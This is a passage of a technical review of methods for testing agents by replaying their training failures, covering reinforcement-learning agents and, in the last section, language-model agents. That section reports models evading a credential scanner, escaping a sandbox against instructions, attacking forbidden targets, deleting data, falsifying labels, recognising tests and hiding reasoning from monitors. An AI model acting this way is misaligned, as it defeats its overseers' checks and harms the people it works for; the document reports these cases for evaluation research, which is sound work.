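Nearly all of these methods look for weaknesses in one particular agent. Developers usually train several, with different settings or random starting points, and a new search for each is expensive. Betten and colleagues' method collects a set of difficult cases once, for use on any agent that learns the same task. It takes candidate cases from any source, runs m different trained policies on each and gives it a difficulty score:

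- the share of the m policies that fail, if at least one policy passes;
- zero, if they all fail, because the case may be unsolvable.

To make the collection varied, the method places each case on a grid according to how differently the policies behave and how uncertain their first action is. It keeps only the most difficult case in each cell.

Betten and colleagues used 15 policies to choose test cases for their Atari games, then ran those cases on the 20 other strong policies. Among the cases MDPFuzz found, those chosen by difficulty score made the other policies fail 5 to 17 percentage points more often than those chosen because a single policy had failed them. In Seaquest, for example, the failure rate rose from 50% to 61%. It rose to 92% when the search itself looked for cases with a high difficulty score, instead of selecting them from MDPFuzz's results afterwards.

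Running more policies gives diminishing returns. The computation grows in proportion to the number of policies, but going from m policies to m + 1 raises the highest possible score by only 1/(m(m + 1)). That is 17 percentage points from two policies to three and 0.4 from 15 to 16. Betten and colleagues trained each policy for 200 million steps, so the method makes most sense for a team that already has a collection of trained agents.

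The grid matters most in Space Invaders. The 2,500 most difficult cases were nearly all the same emergency, and they led the tested policies through only about two different observations per case, compared with about 31 for the cases from the grid.

A shared collection is bad at finding weaknesses unique to one agent. If only one policy in 15 fails a case, its score is 1/15, and any case in the same cell that two policies fail will replace it. If the weakness is unique to an agent outside the 15, the method has no information about it. Because Betten and colleagues counted only losses within ten steps, their collections also cannot reveal bad decisions that lead to a loss only later.

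Early-training failures could be a good source of candidate test cases. Running other policies on these cases would show which are hard for every policy, and the cases that only the agent under test still fails would be the ones to debug first.

### The methods side by side

In the table, "weights" means direct access to the numbers inside the agent's network. Every method needs to be able to run the agent.

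| Method | Training log | Weights | Realism of the failures | Simulator cost | New types of failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure replay | Configurations and outcomes | No | High, ordinary starting situations | Low, one or more runs per recorded failure | No | No |
| Log-based predictor | Configurations and outcomes, sometimes every step | No | High for configurations from the generator, less certain for altered ones | Low, often tens or hundreds of runs | Yes, if they resemble recorded ones | Yes, with reweighting |
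| Observation attack | No | Usually | Low, unless the sensor can make such errors | A few episodes, or a full training run for learned attacks | Yes, overreaction to small changes | No |
| Adversarial policy | No, but old checkpoints help | No | Depends on whether such an opponent could exist | High, millions of steps | Yes, bad reactions to others | Lower bound on the worst case |
| Fuzzing | No | No | Same as for altered configurations | High, a run for every candidate | Yes | No |
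| Reference-trace testing | No | No | Mixed, some states are ones the agent would avoid | One search per task, then a few runs per agent | Yes, failures to recover | No |
| Adaptive stress testing | No | No | High if the model of random events is right | High, a long search | Yes, failures caused by bad luck | Lower bound only |
| Policy-agnostic suite | No, but needs several trained policies | No | Depends on where the cases come from | High to build, low to reuse | Only weaknesses that many agents share | No |

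Methods that need few simulator runs get most of their information before the test begins, from a training log, a solved task or a set of other agents. Without any of these, the tester has to get the same information from simulator runs.

### Which test for which question

If the tester repeats each case often enough, failure replay shows directly, and with little compute, whether training has fixed the agent's earlier failures. It is also a sensible first test after any change to the agent.

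If an agent fails once in a hundred episodes, a few hundred random tests will show that it can still fail in ordinary use. For a much more reliable agent with a training log, the best choice is a predictor that picks configurations from the generator. Without a log, plain fuzzing is worth trying if a run takes a fraction of a second. Reference-trace testing is also an option if a search program can solve the task, and it does not depend on how rare the failures are.

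Only random testing and reweighted sampling estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary use. An adversarial policy's 86% win rate and an observation attack's 97% success rate measure how often the agent fails when somebody is trying to make it fail, and neither can be converted into that rate.

Adversarial policies test whether somebody could make an agent fail on purpose, so an agent that shares a road, a market or a game with others should be tested against one. The tester should train a new attacker after every repair, because rerunning the old one mostly measures whether the agent has learned to resist that particular attack. If an attacker could reach the agent's sensors, the tester should also use more than one kind of observation attack.

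**Can the agent cope with faulty sensors or bad luck?** Random noise of a realistic size is the first test to try. If the agent passes, an observation attack limited to the sensor's real error shows how bad the worst case is, and stress testing does the same for events in the environment.

A policy-agnostic suite is useful for deciding which of several agents to develop further, because it gives every candidate the same difficult cases and so makes their results comparable. Replaying one agent's training failures on all of them would be unfair, because only that agent has practised on those cases.

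## What happens when the recorded failures are also used for training?

A developer who finds persistent failures will want to fix them, and the obvious way is to train the agent on those cases. This worked for all three of Biagiola and Tonella's agents. But passing those cases afterwards only shows that the agent has practised them, so it is hard to use the same recorded failure both to improve the agent and to test it.

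### A perfect replay score for an unreliable car

Suppose a generator can produce a million different tracks and a car always crashes on 10,000 of them, so its failure rate p is 1%. The training log contains 100 of these tracks, and the developer trains the car on them until it passes every one. Suppose that for each of these tracks, the car also learns to handle only three others that are nearly identical, so the extra training fixes 400 tracks. The training also changes the network so that the car crashes on 200 tracks it used to pass.

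The car's pass rate on the replay list has gone from 0% to 100%, but 9,800 tracks still make it crash, so its true failure rate has only fallen from 1% to 0.98%. In general, the failure rate after a repair is

p′ = p × u + (1 − p) × b,

where u is the share of old failures that remain and b is the share of old passes that have become failures. Here u is 96% and b is about 0.02%. Replaying the retrained cases suggests that u is zero, and it provides no information about b.

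If the developer trains on only 70 of the tracks and keeps the other 30 for testing, the problem is easy to see.

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 70 retrained tracks | 0 passes | 70 passes |
| 30 held-back tracks | 0 passes | 0 or 1 passes, most likely |
| 1,000 random tracks | about 10 crashes | about 10 crashes |
| True failure rate | 1% | 0.99% |

Testing on the held-back tracks also takes far fewer drives than testing on random ones. If the repair had fixed half of all failures, the car would now pass about 15 of the 30 held-back tracks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the same improvement with random tracks, the developer would need about 4,700 drives with each version of the car.

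However, the old failures cannot include any of the 200 tracks that the car passed before the repair and now fails. To find these, the developer also has to test configurations that the agent passed before.

### Methods that bring hard cases back during training

Some training algorithms choose which configurations to repeat while the agent is still learning. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced a widely used one, PLR. Before each episode, PLR gives the agent either a new level (the usual term for a configuration in games) or an earlier one that the agent seems likely to learn from.

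To score a level, PLR measures how badly the agent's value network V predicted the reward there. At step t, the prediction error is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward, s_t is the state and γ discounts later rewards. The level's score is the average size of the accumulated errors over an episode of T steps:

S = (1/T) × sum over t of |δ_t + (γλ)δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + …|,

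where λ sets how much the later errors count.

Suppose the only reward is 1 for finishing the level. If the agent always fails, the network learns to predict 0, and if the agent always succeeds, it learns to predict 1. Both predictions are right, so the score is about 0. If the agent succeeds half the time, the network predicts 0.5 and is always wrong by 0.5. In this simple case, the score averages 2q(1 − q), where q is the agent's probability of failing the level. PLR therefore mostly repeats levels that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, so an agent can finish training with persistent failures that it has hardly practised.

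PLR ranks the levels by score and repeats each with a probability proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β). In the main experiments β was 0.1, so the weight is (1/rank)^10 and the highest-scoring level gets 99.9% of the probability. A level's score changes each time the agent plays it, so another level soon takes the top rank.

Like pass and fail labels, these scores become stale. PLR therefore chooses a share ρ of its repeats, usually 10%, with probability proportional to how long ago the agent last played each level. Jiang and colleagues found that PLR beat ordinary training only when it used both the scores and this correction.

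They tested PLR on 16 games, with 200 training levels per game, and measured the final agents' scores on levels they had never played. On average, PLR scored 28% higher than training that repeated all levels equally often, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. The score rose from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish but stayed at 5.5 in Maze. A method that alters the game's images raised the average score by 30% by itself and by 76% when combined with PLR. These results are good evidence that practising on selected levels also improves play on new ones.

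### Learning only from the repeated levels

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, changed the method in two ways. First, they scored levels by estimated regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. An impossible level has zero regret, so in theory the agent never wastes practice on it. Since nobody knows the best possible reward, one of their estimates uses the highest reward the agent has ever achieved on that level:

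(1/T) × sum over t of (R_max − V(s_t)).

This score is high for a level that the agent once passed but now predicts it will fail, so it could help reduce forgetting. But if the agent has never passed a level, R_max is low and so is the score, even if the level can be passed.

Their second change was to train the agent only on repeated levels. It still plays new random levels so that the algorithm can score them. They call this version PLR⊥. In a car-racing game, they trained agents on random tracks and tested them on copies of 20 Formula One tracks, which the training generator could not produce. PLR⊥ did significantly better than PLR, although it learned from only half as much driving.

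Jiang and colleagues also prove that if this kind of training reaches an equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is as low as possible, but they do not prove that training reaches one. Even at equilibrium, the guarantee covers the worst level, not the average failure rate p on the levels the generator usually produces. An agent could improve on rare hard tracks and get slightly worse on common ones.

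Later methods still repeat levels but choose or make them differently. ACCEL, described in *TRACED* (2025), makes small edits to high-regret levels, such as moving blocks in a maze, and keeps the useful results. This is very close to a seeded search, except that the agent trains on what the search finds. *PACE* (2026) argues that regret measures what an agent could learn in theory, so choosing levels by regret tends to select ones that are too hard for the agent at its current stage. Sampling for Learnability (SFL) replaces regret with q(1 − q), estimated by running the agent on each level several times.

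The newer methods do not always perform better. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compared PLR⊥, ACCEL and SFL on four-legged robots, and none of the three was best on every measure. PLR's basic method also remains in use. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses which levels to repeat by combining score and time since last play, as PLR does.

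These methods make the training log harder for a tester to interpret. The agent may have practised one recorded failure hundreds of times and another only once, so the log should include how often the agent trained on each configuration.

### Repairing a finished agent

A developer can also test the agent after training and then fix what the test finds. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) did this with agents that play Super Mario Bros. They tested the agents from boundary states, where a search program had found that the game could easily go wrong.

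Their repair does not train on the failures themselves. A genetic algorithm first plays the game for 5,000 episodes to collect varied, successful runs. The repair then:

1. lists the boundary states from which the agent failed;
2. takes the steps of the successful runs that lie close to those states (in Mario, close means a similar horizontal position);
3. mixes these steps with the agent's own recent play, raising their share gradually from zero to half so that the training data does not change abruptly;
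4. trains the agent on the mixture, and then for 5,000 more episodes in the game.

For comparison, they trained the original agent in the ordinary way for 15,000 more episodes, which did not make it safer on either of the two Mario levels they tested.

On Level 3, the first repair cut test failures to nearly zero, but the agent still scored poorly because it kept dying at a point the tests did not cover. Tappler and colleagues noticed this from the episode lengths, added successful runs from around that point and repaired the agent again. The score then rose and test failures stayed low.

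On Level 4, the first repair fixed most of the old failures but caused others, and the agent failed more tests than before. The second repair fixed most of these failures, but in three of five runs one test still failed. The test suite revealed the new failures because it also contained boundary states that the agent had passed. Replaying only the old failures would have made the first repair look successful.

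They also repaired an agent that has to cross three rooms containing lava. According to the text, the share of failed tests fell from 0.16 to 0.0062, a 26-fold improvement, but the accompanying chart's axis only goes up to about 0.03. The starting figure was probably 0.016, which would make the improvement about 2.6-fold.

All of these experiments used the same tests to find failures and to check the repairs. The agent took a random action at 1% of test steps, so it did not face exactly the same situation every time. This is a weak safeguard, as the unnoticed deaths on Level 3 show.

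Running a new search after the repair is a better test. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) describes the repair of a neural network for ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The researchers worked out by hand what the network should have done in each crash their fuzzer had found, then trained it on those answers. When they ran the fuzzer again, it found 55 crashes, 73% fewer than before. These were new cases, but a fuzzer tends to find the same kinds of crashes it found before, and the repair had targeted those kinds.

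*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) repairs agents by training them on the crashes from one fuzzer, then tests them with the others. Training on most fuzzers' crashes made the agents more robust. Crashes from QDFuzz led to the largest gains, but repairs using crashes from SeqDivFuzz carried over best to other fuzzers. Some repairs, including those using crashes from random testing, could lower the agent's overall performance and introduce new faults.

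### Training on some failures and testing on others

Xu and colleagues suggest that the failures their method finds could make retraining more effective, but they did not test this. The closest experiment used a robot policy trained by imitating people, so its failures came from running the finished policy, not from a reinforcement learning log.

In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) started with one policy that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions for tasks such as putting a book on a shelf. They collected 629 of its failures, 245 for training and 384 for testing, using random seeds they had assigned to the two groups beforehand. A person took control of the robot at ten moments near the start of each training failure and finished the task each time. The researchers then trained copies of the policy on 2,320 of these rescues, from 232 failures.

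To test the copies, they put the robot back into the middle of each held-back failure and let it continue by itself, three times per failure. This measures whether the policy can recover from a mistake, which failure replay does not. They also tested each copy from ordinary starting positions.

| Version of the policy | Recovers from held-back failures | Succeeds from ordinary starts |
|---|---|---|
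| Before retraining | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| More training on the original examples | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Training on the rescues | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Training on both | 45.3% | 27.5% |

(The recovery figures cover the 240 held-back failures at the three easier difficulty levels.)

Training on the rescues more than doubled the policy's recovery rate on failures it had never practised, so it learned more than 232 individual fixes. But its success rate from ordinary starts fell by two thirds, and it never succeeded in five of the ten task groups. Testing only on held-back failures would have missed this decline and made a much worse policy look better.

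Some of this loss occurred because the policy copied the slow movements of the person steering the robot. Training on both kinds of data kept more of the ordinary skill, but this advantage nearly vanished under a stricter time limit (2.7% against 0.5%, compared with 33.6% before retraining). Li and colleagues tested one policy, one human operator and one training run of each version, so the numbers could vary a good deal.

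The controls are useful for any agent. Even without retraining, the policy recovered in 22.2% of the repeated attempts, so counting every recovery as an improvement would overstate the effect of the rescues. Comparison with a version trained longer on the original examples shows that extra training alone did not explain the gain.

### How to keep some failures for testing

The agent has already learned from every recorded failure once, so holding a failure back only prevents further practice on it. To get failures the agent has never learned from, a developer can use the idea behind PLR⊥ and let the agent play some training episodes without updating the network. If the developer reserves 1,000 of 10,000 training episodes for this and the agent fails in 10% of them, the log will contain about 100 such failures. The developer should choose these episodes at random, because selecting by score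 would leave mostly very easy or hopeless cases, and should keep them out of any later repeats.

The training and test sets also have to be really different. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) describes getting more training data by slightly altering recorded failures, for example by moving the robot or an object. If some altered copies of a failure go into training and others into the test, the agent will have practised something almost identical to its test. The developer should therefore split the original failures first and keep all copies of one failure on the same side. Failures from a seeded search may all have started from the same recorded case, and those that did should also be kept on the same side.

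A repair could then go as follows:

1. Split the persistent failures at random, for example 70% for training and 30% for testing.
2. Run the old agent several times on the held-back failures, to measure how often it passes them by luck.
3. Retrain the agent on the training part, mixed with ordinary episodes.
4. Run the new agent on the retrained failures, the held-back failures and a random sample of ordinary configurations, and report the three results separately.
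5. Search for new failures of the repaired agent.

The failures used for retraining show whether it had any effect on its targets. The held-back failures give an estimate of u, the share of old failures that remain, as long as they resemble the agent's other failures. The ordinary configurations that the old agent passed give an estimate of b, the rate of new failures. If the retrained agent passes all 30 held-back cases, u is probably below 10%. With an original failure rate of 1%, the old failures would then contribute at most 0.1% to the new rate. To show that retraining has added no more than 0.1% of new failures, the agent would have to pass about 3,000 ordinary configurations without a failure.

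A small log of failures is hard to split between training and testing. Xu and colleagues' parking agent had only about 47 persistent failures, so holding back 30% leaves 14 for testing. Even if the repaired agent passed all 14, up to about 19% of its old failures could remain, at 95% confidence.

A held-back set also becomes less reliable as a test with repeated use. If the developer examines the cases that still fail and trains on them, those cases can no longer serve as a test. Choosing the best of several repairs by their held-back results also inflates the measured success rate, though less. Suppose five repairs each fix half of the failures and the developer tests each on 30 held-back cases. The best-scoring repair will pass about 61% of them on average, by luck alone. A final test on cases that weren't used to choose the repair avoids this.

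In the last step's new search, a failure predictor trained on the old log still gives high scores to the areas that the repair has just fixed, so the search may find no failures even though the agent fails elsewhere. Adding the repaired agent's own runs to the predictor's training data helps, and so does mixing random configurations into the search. If the search uses an adversarial policy, the developer has to train a new one, as Gleave and colleagues did for their repaired runner.

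## Does the method work for agents built on language models?

Developers of language-model agents already reuse old failures as tests, usually by putting a later release into situations where an earlier one misbehaved. Testers ran the finished car and humanoid agents on failures from their own early training, but none of the published experiments described below does this with a language-model agent.

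A language-model agent, such as a coding assistant, reads a request, then writes commands and reads the results until it considers the task finished. Its configuration is the prompt, the tools it can use and the saved state of everything those tools can reach, such as files, databases and accounts.

Failure is harder to define for a language-model agent than for a car. A test program can show whether the agent fixed a bug, but probably not whether it deleted a colleague's files along the way. Training may also make some early failures more common. The humanoid lost reward every time it fell, so training discouraged every recorded failure. A language-model agent, however, can earn its full reward by doing something its developers would forbid, if the scoring program misses it, and training then reinforces that behaviour.

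### Replaying an incident

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. For example, when a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, it split the credential into two pieces and joined them at run time so the scanner would not detect it.

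OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better on long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. It then replayed "a small set" of the internal environments where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which timed out before it ran.

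OpenAI does not report how many environments there were or how often the model misbehaved again, so there is no persistence rate to compare with the parking agent's 40%. Some of the behaviour must have persisted, because the safeguards had misbehaviour to catch. But the replay mainly tested the monitor, because a model that misbehaved as often as before would produce the same result if the monitor stopped it.

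Earlier models' failures can be a poor guide to how a newer model will fail. OpenAI had told the same model to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment that blocked outside access, and made the submission. Earlier models gave up at such barriers, so a list of their failures would not have included this one.

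Cars and humanoids mostly fail because they lack skill, so their early versions produce plenty of failures to learn from. But a language-model agent can fail by breaking out of its sandbox, which takes skill that an early checkpoint may not have.

### New tests modelled on old failures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests built from the failures of earlier models. One uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. The second measure is close to a persistence rate. OpenAI found that Astra was significantly less likely to repeat reported errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

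Another test uses prompts that attacker programs wrote to get harmful answers out of earlier models. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use in training. OpenAI points out that the older models score badly because the attackers designed the prompts to beat them. Any replay across versions is biased towards the newer model in this way.

OpenAI developed a third test after an incident at the AI model host Hugging Face involving difficult problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. The test uses the hardest of these problems, with a second, easier target planted outside the assigned task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on this forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. The improvement was smaller on a broader test in simulated workplace applications, where the rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes fell from 8.0% to 3.0% under the standard instructions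 about asking for confirmation.

The UK's AI Security Institute based a different test on observed attacks on open-source software. It gave Astra simulated hacking problems in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra went after targets outside the assignment in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. A model with a perfect score on one recreated incident can therefore still fail in a similar situation.

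### Failed prompts compared with ordinary ones

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared replaying failures with replaying ordinary use. For ordinary use, they took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They call this deployment simulation. For failures, they used an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.

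One study tested whether deployment simulation or old failures better predicted if each of nine kinds of harmful content would become more or less common after each of three GPT-5-series releases. In the 13 cases where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation got the direction right 12 times, and predictions based on old failures were right 7 times. Over all 27 cases, they were right 20 and 16 times, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

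The table shows some results for the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

| Kind of harmful content | Bad replies to prompts that had caused failures | Bad replies in real use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 56.0 → 63.4 |

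GPT-5.4 passed every prompt on the list for non-violent wrongdoing, much like the humanoid that had learned to handle all its recorded falls, but its failure rate in real use barely changed. No version failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts did not reveal a more than fivefold rise in the failure rate in real use.

The old prompts are still a very efficient way to find failures. GPT-5.4 gave a bad reply to 21% of the harassment prompts and to about 0.06% of ordinary messages, a ratio of roughly 330. This ratio is much higher than those for the parking, humanoid and DonkeyCar agents, partly because GPT-5.4 fails so rarely in ordinary use.

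Deployment simulation predicted how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same, and it was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds. It also misses rare events. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of including one.

### Rebuilding the environment

The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

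To find the cause, they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations on GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining error had to come from the replay system or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the replay system, and without those the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Anyone who replays failures can use the same control. If the old model no longer misbehaves in a replay of its own failure, a pass by the new model is weak evidence that the new model has fixed the problem.

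Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because nobody can restore a whole company network to an earlier state, and it would be unsafe to run an untested model on the live one. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that it could not tell the difference.

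### Judges, and models that recognise a test

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used this method on 54,218 past tasks that employees had given its coding agent, Codex. An automated monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. If the two models were equally safe, a gap of about ten would be typical, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap of 39. The totals don't show whether Astra failed on the same tasks as Sol.

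A monitor's mistakes matter more when failures are rare. Suppose it wrongly flagged one harmless run in 2,000. About 27 flags for each model would then be false, leaving 46 real ones for Sol and seven for Astra, a much bigger improvement than in the raw counts. The monitor could also have missed real failures. It relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before acting, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Part of the drop may therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor could no longer detect.

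Unlike a car, a language model can suspect that it is being tested, and it may behave better as a result. Astra's reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol in the tasks where neither model voiced a suspicion, though this doesn't rule out suspicions that Astra never wrote down.

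Replaying real situations makes tests harder for a model to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to pick out tests, it identified 99% to 100% of runs from conventional evaluations but only 5.1% of replayed conversations. It mistook real conversations for tests at about the same rate, 5.4%.

### One run per prompt is not enough

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. OpenAI notes that its replayed runs would not necessarily produce the same misbehaviour each time. When Apollo Research tested Astra, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 100 runs, the number Apollo used for Sol, would have missed the falsification 84% of the time.

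*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repeated sampling on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered each request once with its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. More sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until each had answered every request about 1,000 times.

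To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling from an altered copy of the model, as Yang and colleagues do. They make the copy unsafe by adding a vector to its internal activations instead of changing its weights. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, and they need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random testing. The unsafe copy has the same role as the early checkpoints in the humanoid test, but the tester makes it on purpose and needs no training log. The tester does need the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason at length.

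They also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one question about demeaning people because of their gender, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of a harmful answer went from zero to 14%. A tester who replays only the exact prompts in a log could miss failures that a paraphrase would trigger, so something like a seeded search may be even more useful here than for cars.

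### Forecasting from the worst few prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address a different problem. A developer can test perhaps a thousand prompts, but users will send millions. For each prompt, they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This gives information even when every sampled answer is harmless. They convert p to a score,

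ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of n, where one prompt in n scores at least that high. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reasons to expect a line like this in many cases.

In this invented example, the developer has measured the first two rows, and the line supplies the others.

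| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability at least | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 6.91 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 4.61 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | 3.07 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12.9% | 2.05 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, n, raises ψ by the same amount, which in this example multiplies −ln p by two thirds. So if a model looked fairly safe on 1,000 prompts, the worst of 100,000 prompts would succeed about one time in eight.

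Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast results for up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, because some errors were much larger. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

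Like Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor, Jones and colleagues' method uses frequent, mild evidence to learn about rare failures. Unlike the predictor, it keeps the model fixed and extrapolates from a few prompts to many. It needs no training log, but it estimates only how bad the worst prompt is likely to be, not which prompt it is.

The forecast also requires the test prompts to come from the same distribution as real use. A list of recorded failures would not work, because its ten highest scores would be far higher than those of an ordinary sample of the same size.

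### A language model's own training failures

The experiments closest to early-failure replay compare checkpoints in other ways. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a system card in which Anthropic describes drawing 1,000 test transcripts from a mixture of two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a "helpful-only" version. Another model graded them for signs of refusal and deliberate underperformance. At different points in training, OpenAI tracked how often Astra's behaviour seemed to depend on its reasoning about graders and monitors. Neither experiment tested the finished model in situations where an earlier checkpoint had failed. Developers may do this privately, or someone may have published it elsewhere.

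OpenAI probably already has the training failures this method needs, because it now monitors all of Astra's tool use for misbehaviour, including in training. A developer could save the starting state of each flagged training episode, check that the checkpoint that misbehaved still does so in the restored environment, and then run the finished model from the same state.

Such a test would probably work best for misbehaviour that takes little skill, such as claiming to have finished work the agent never did. It would be less useful for behaviour that appears late in training. For example, OpenAI found that Astra reasoned about its graders slightly more often as training went on, so the early part of a log would contain fewer examples of this than the finished model produces.
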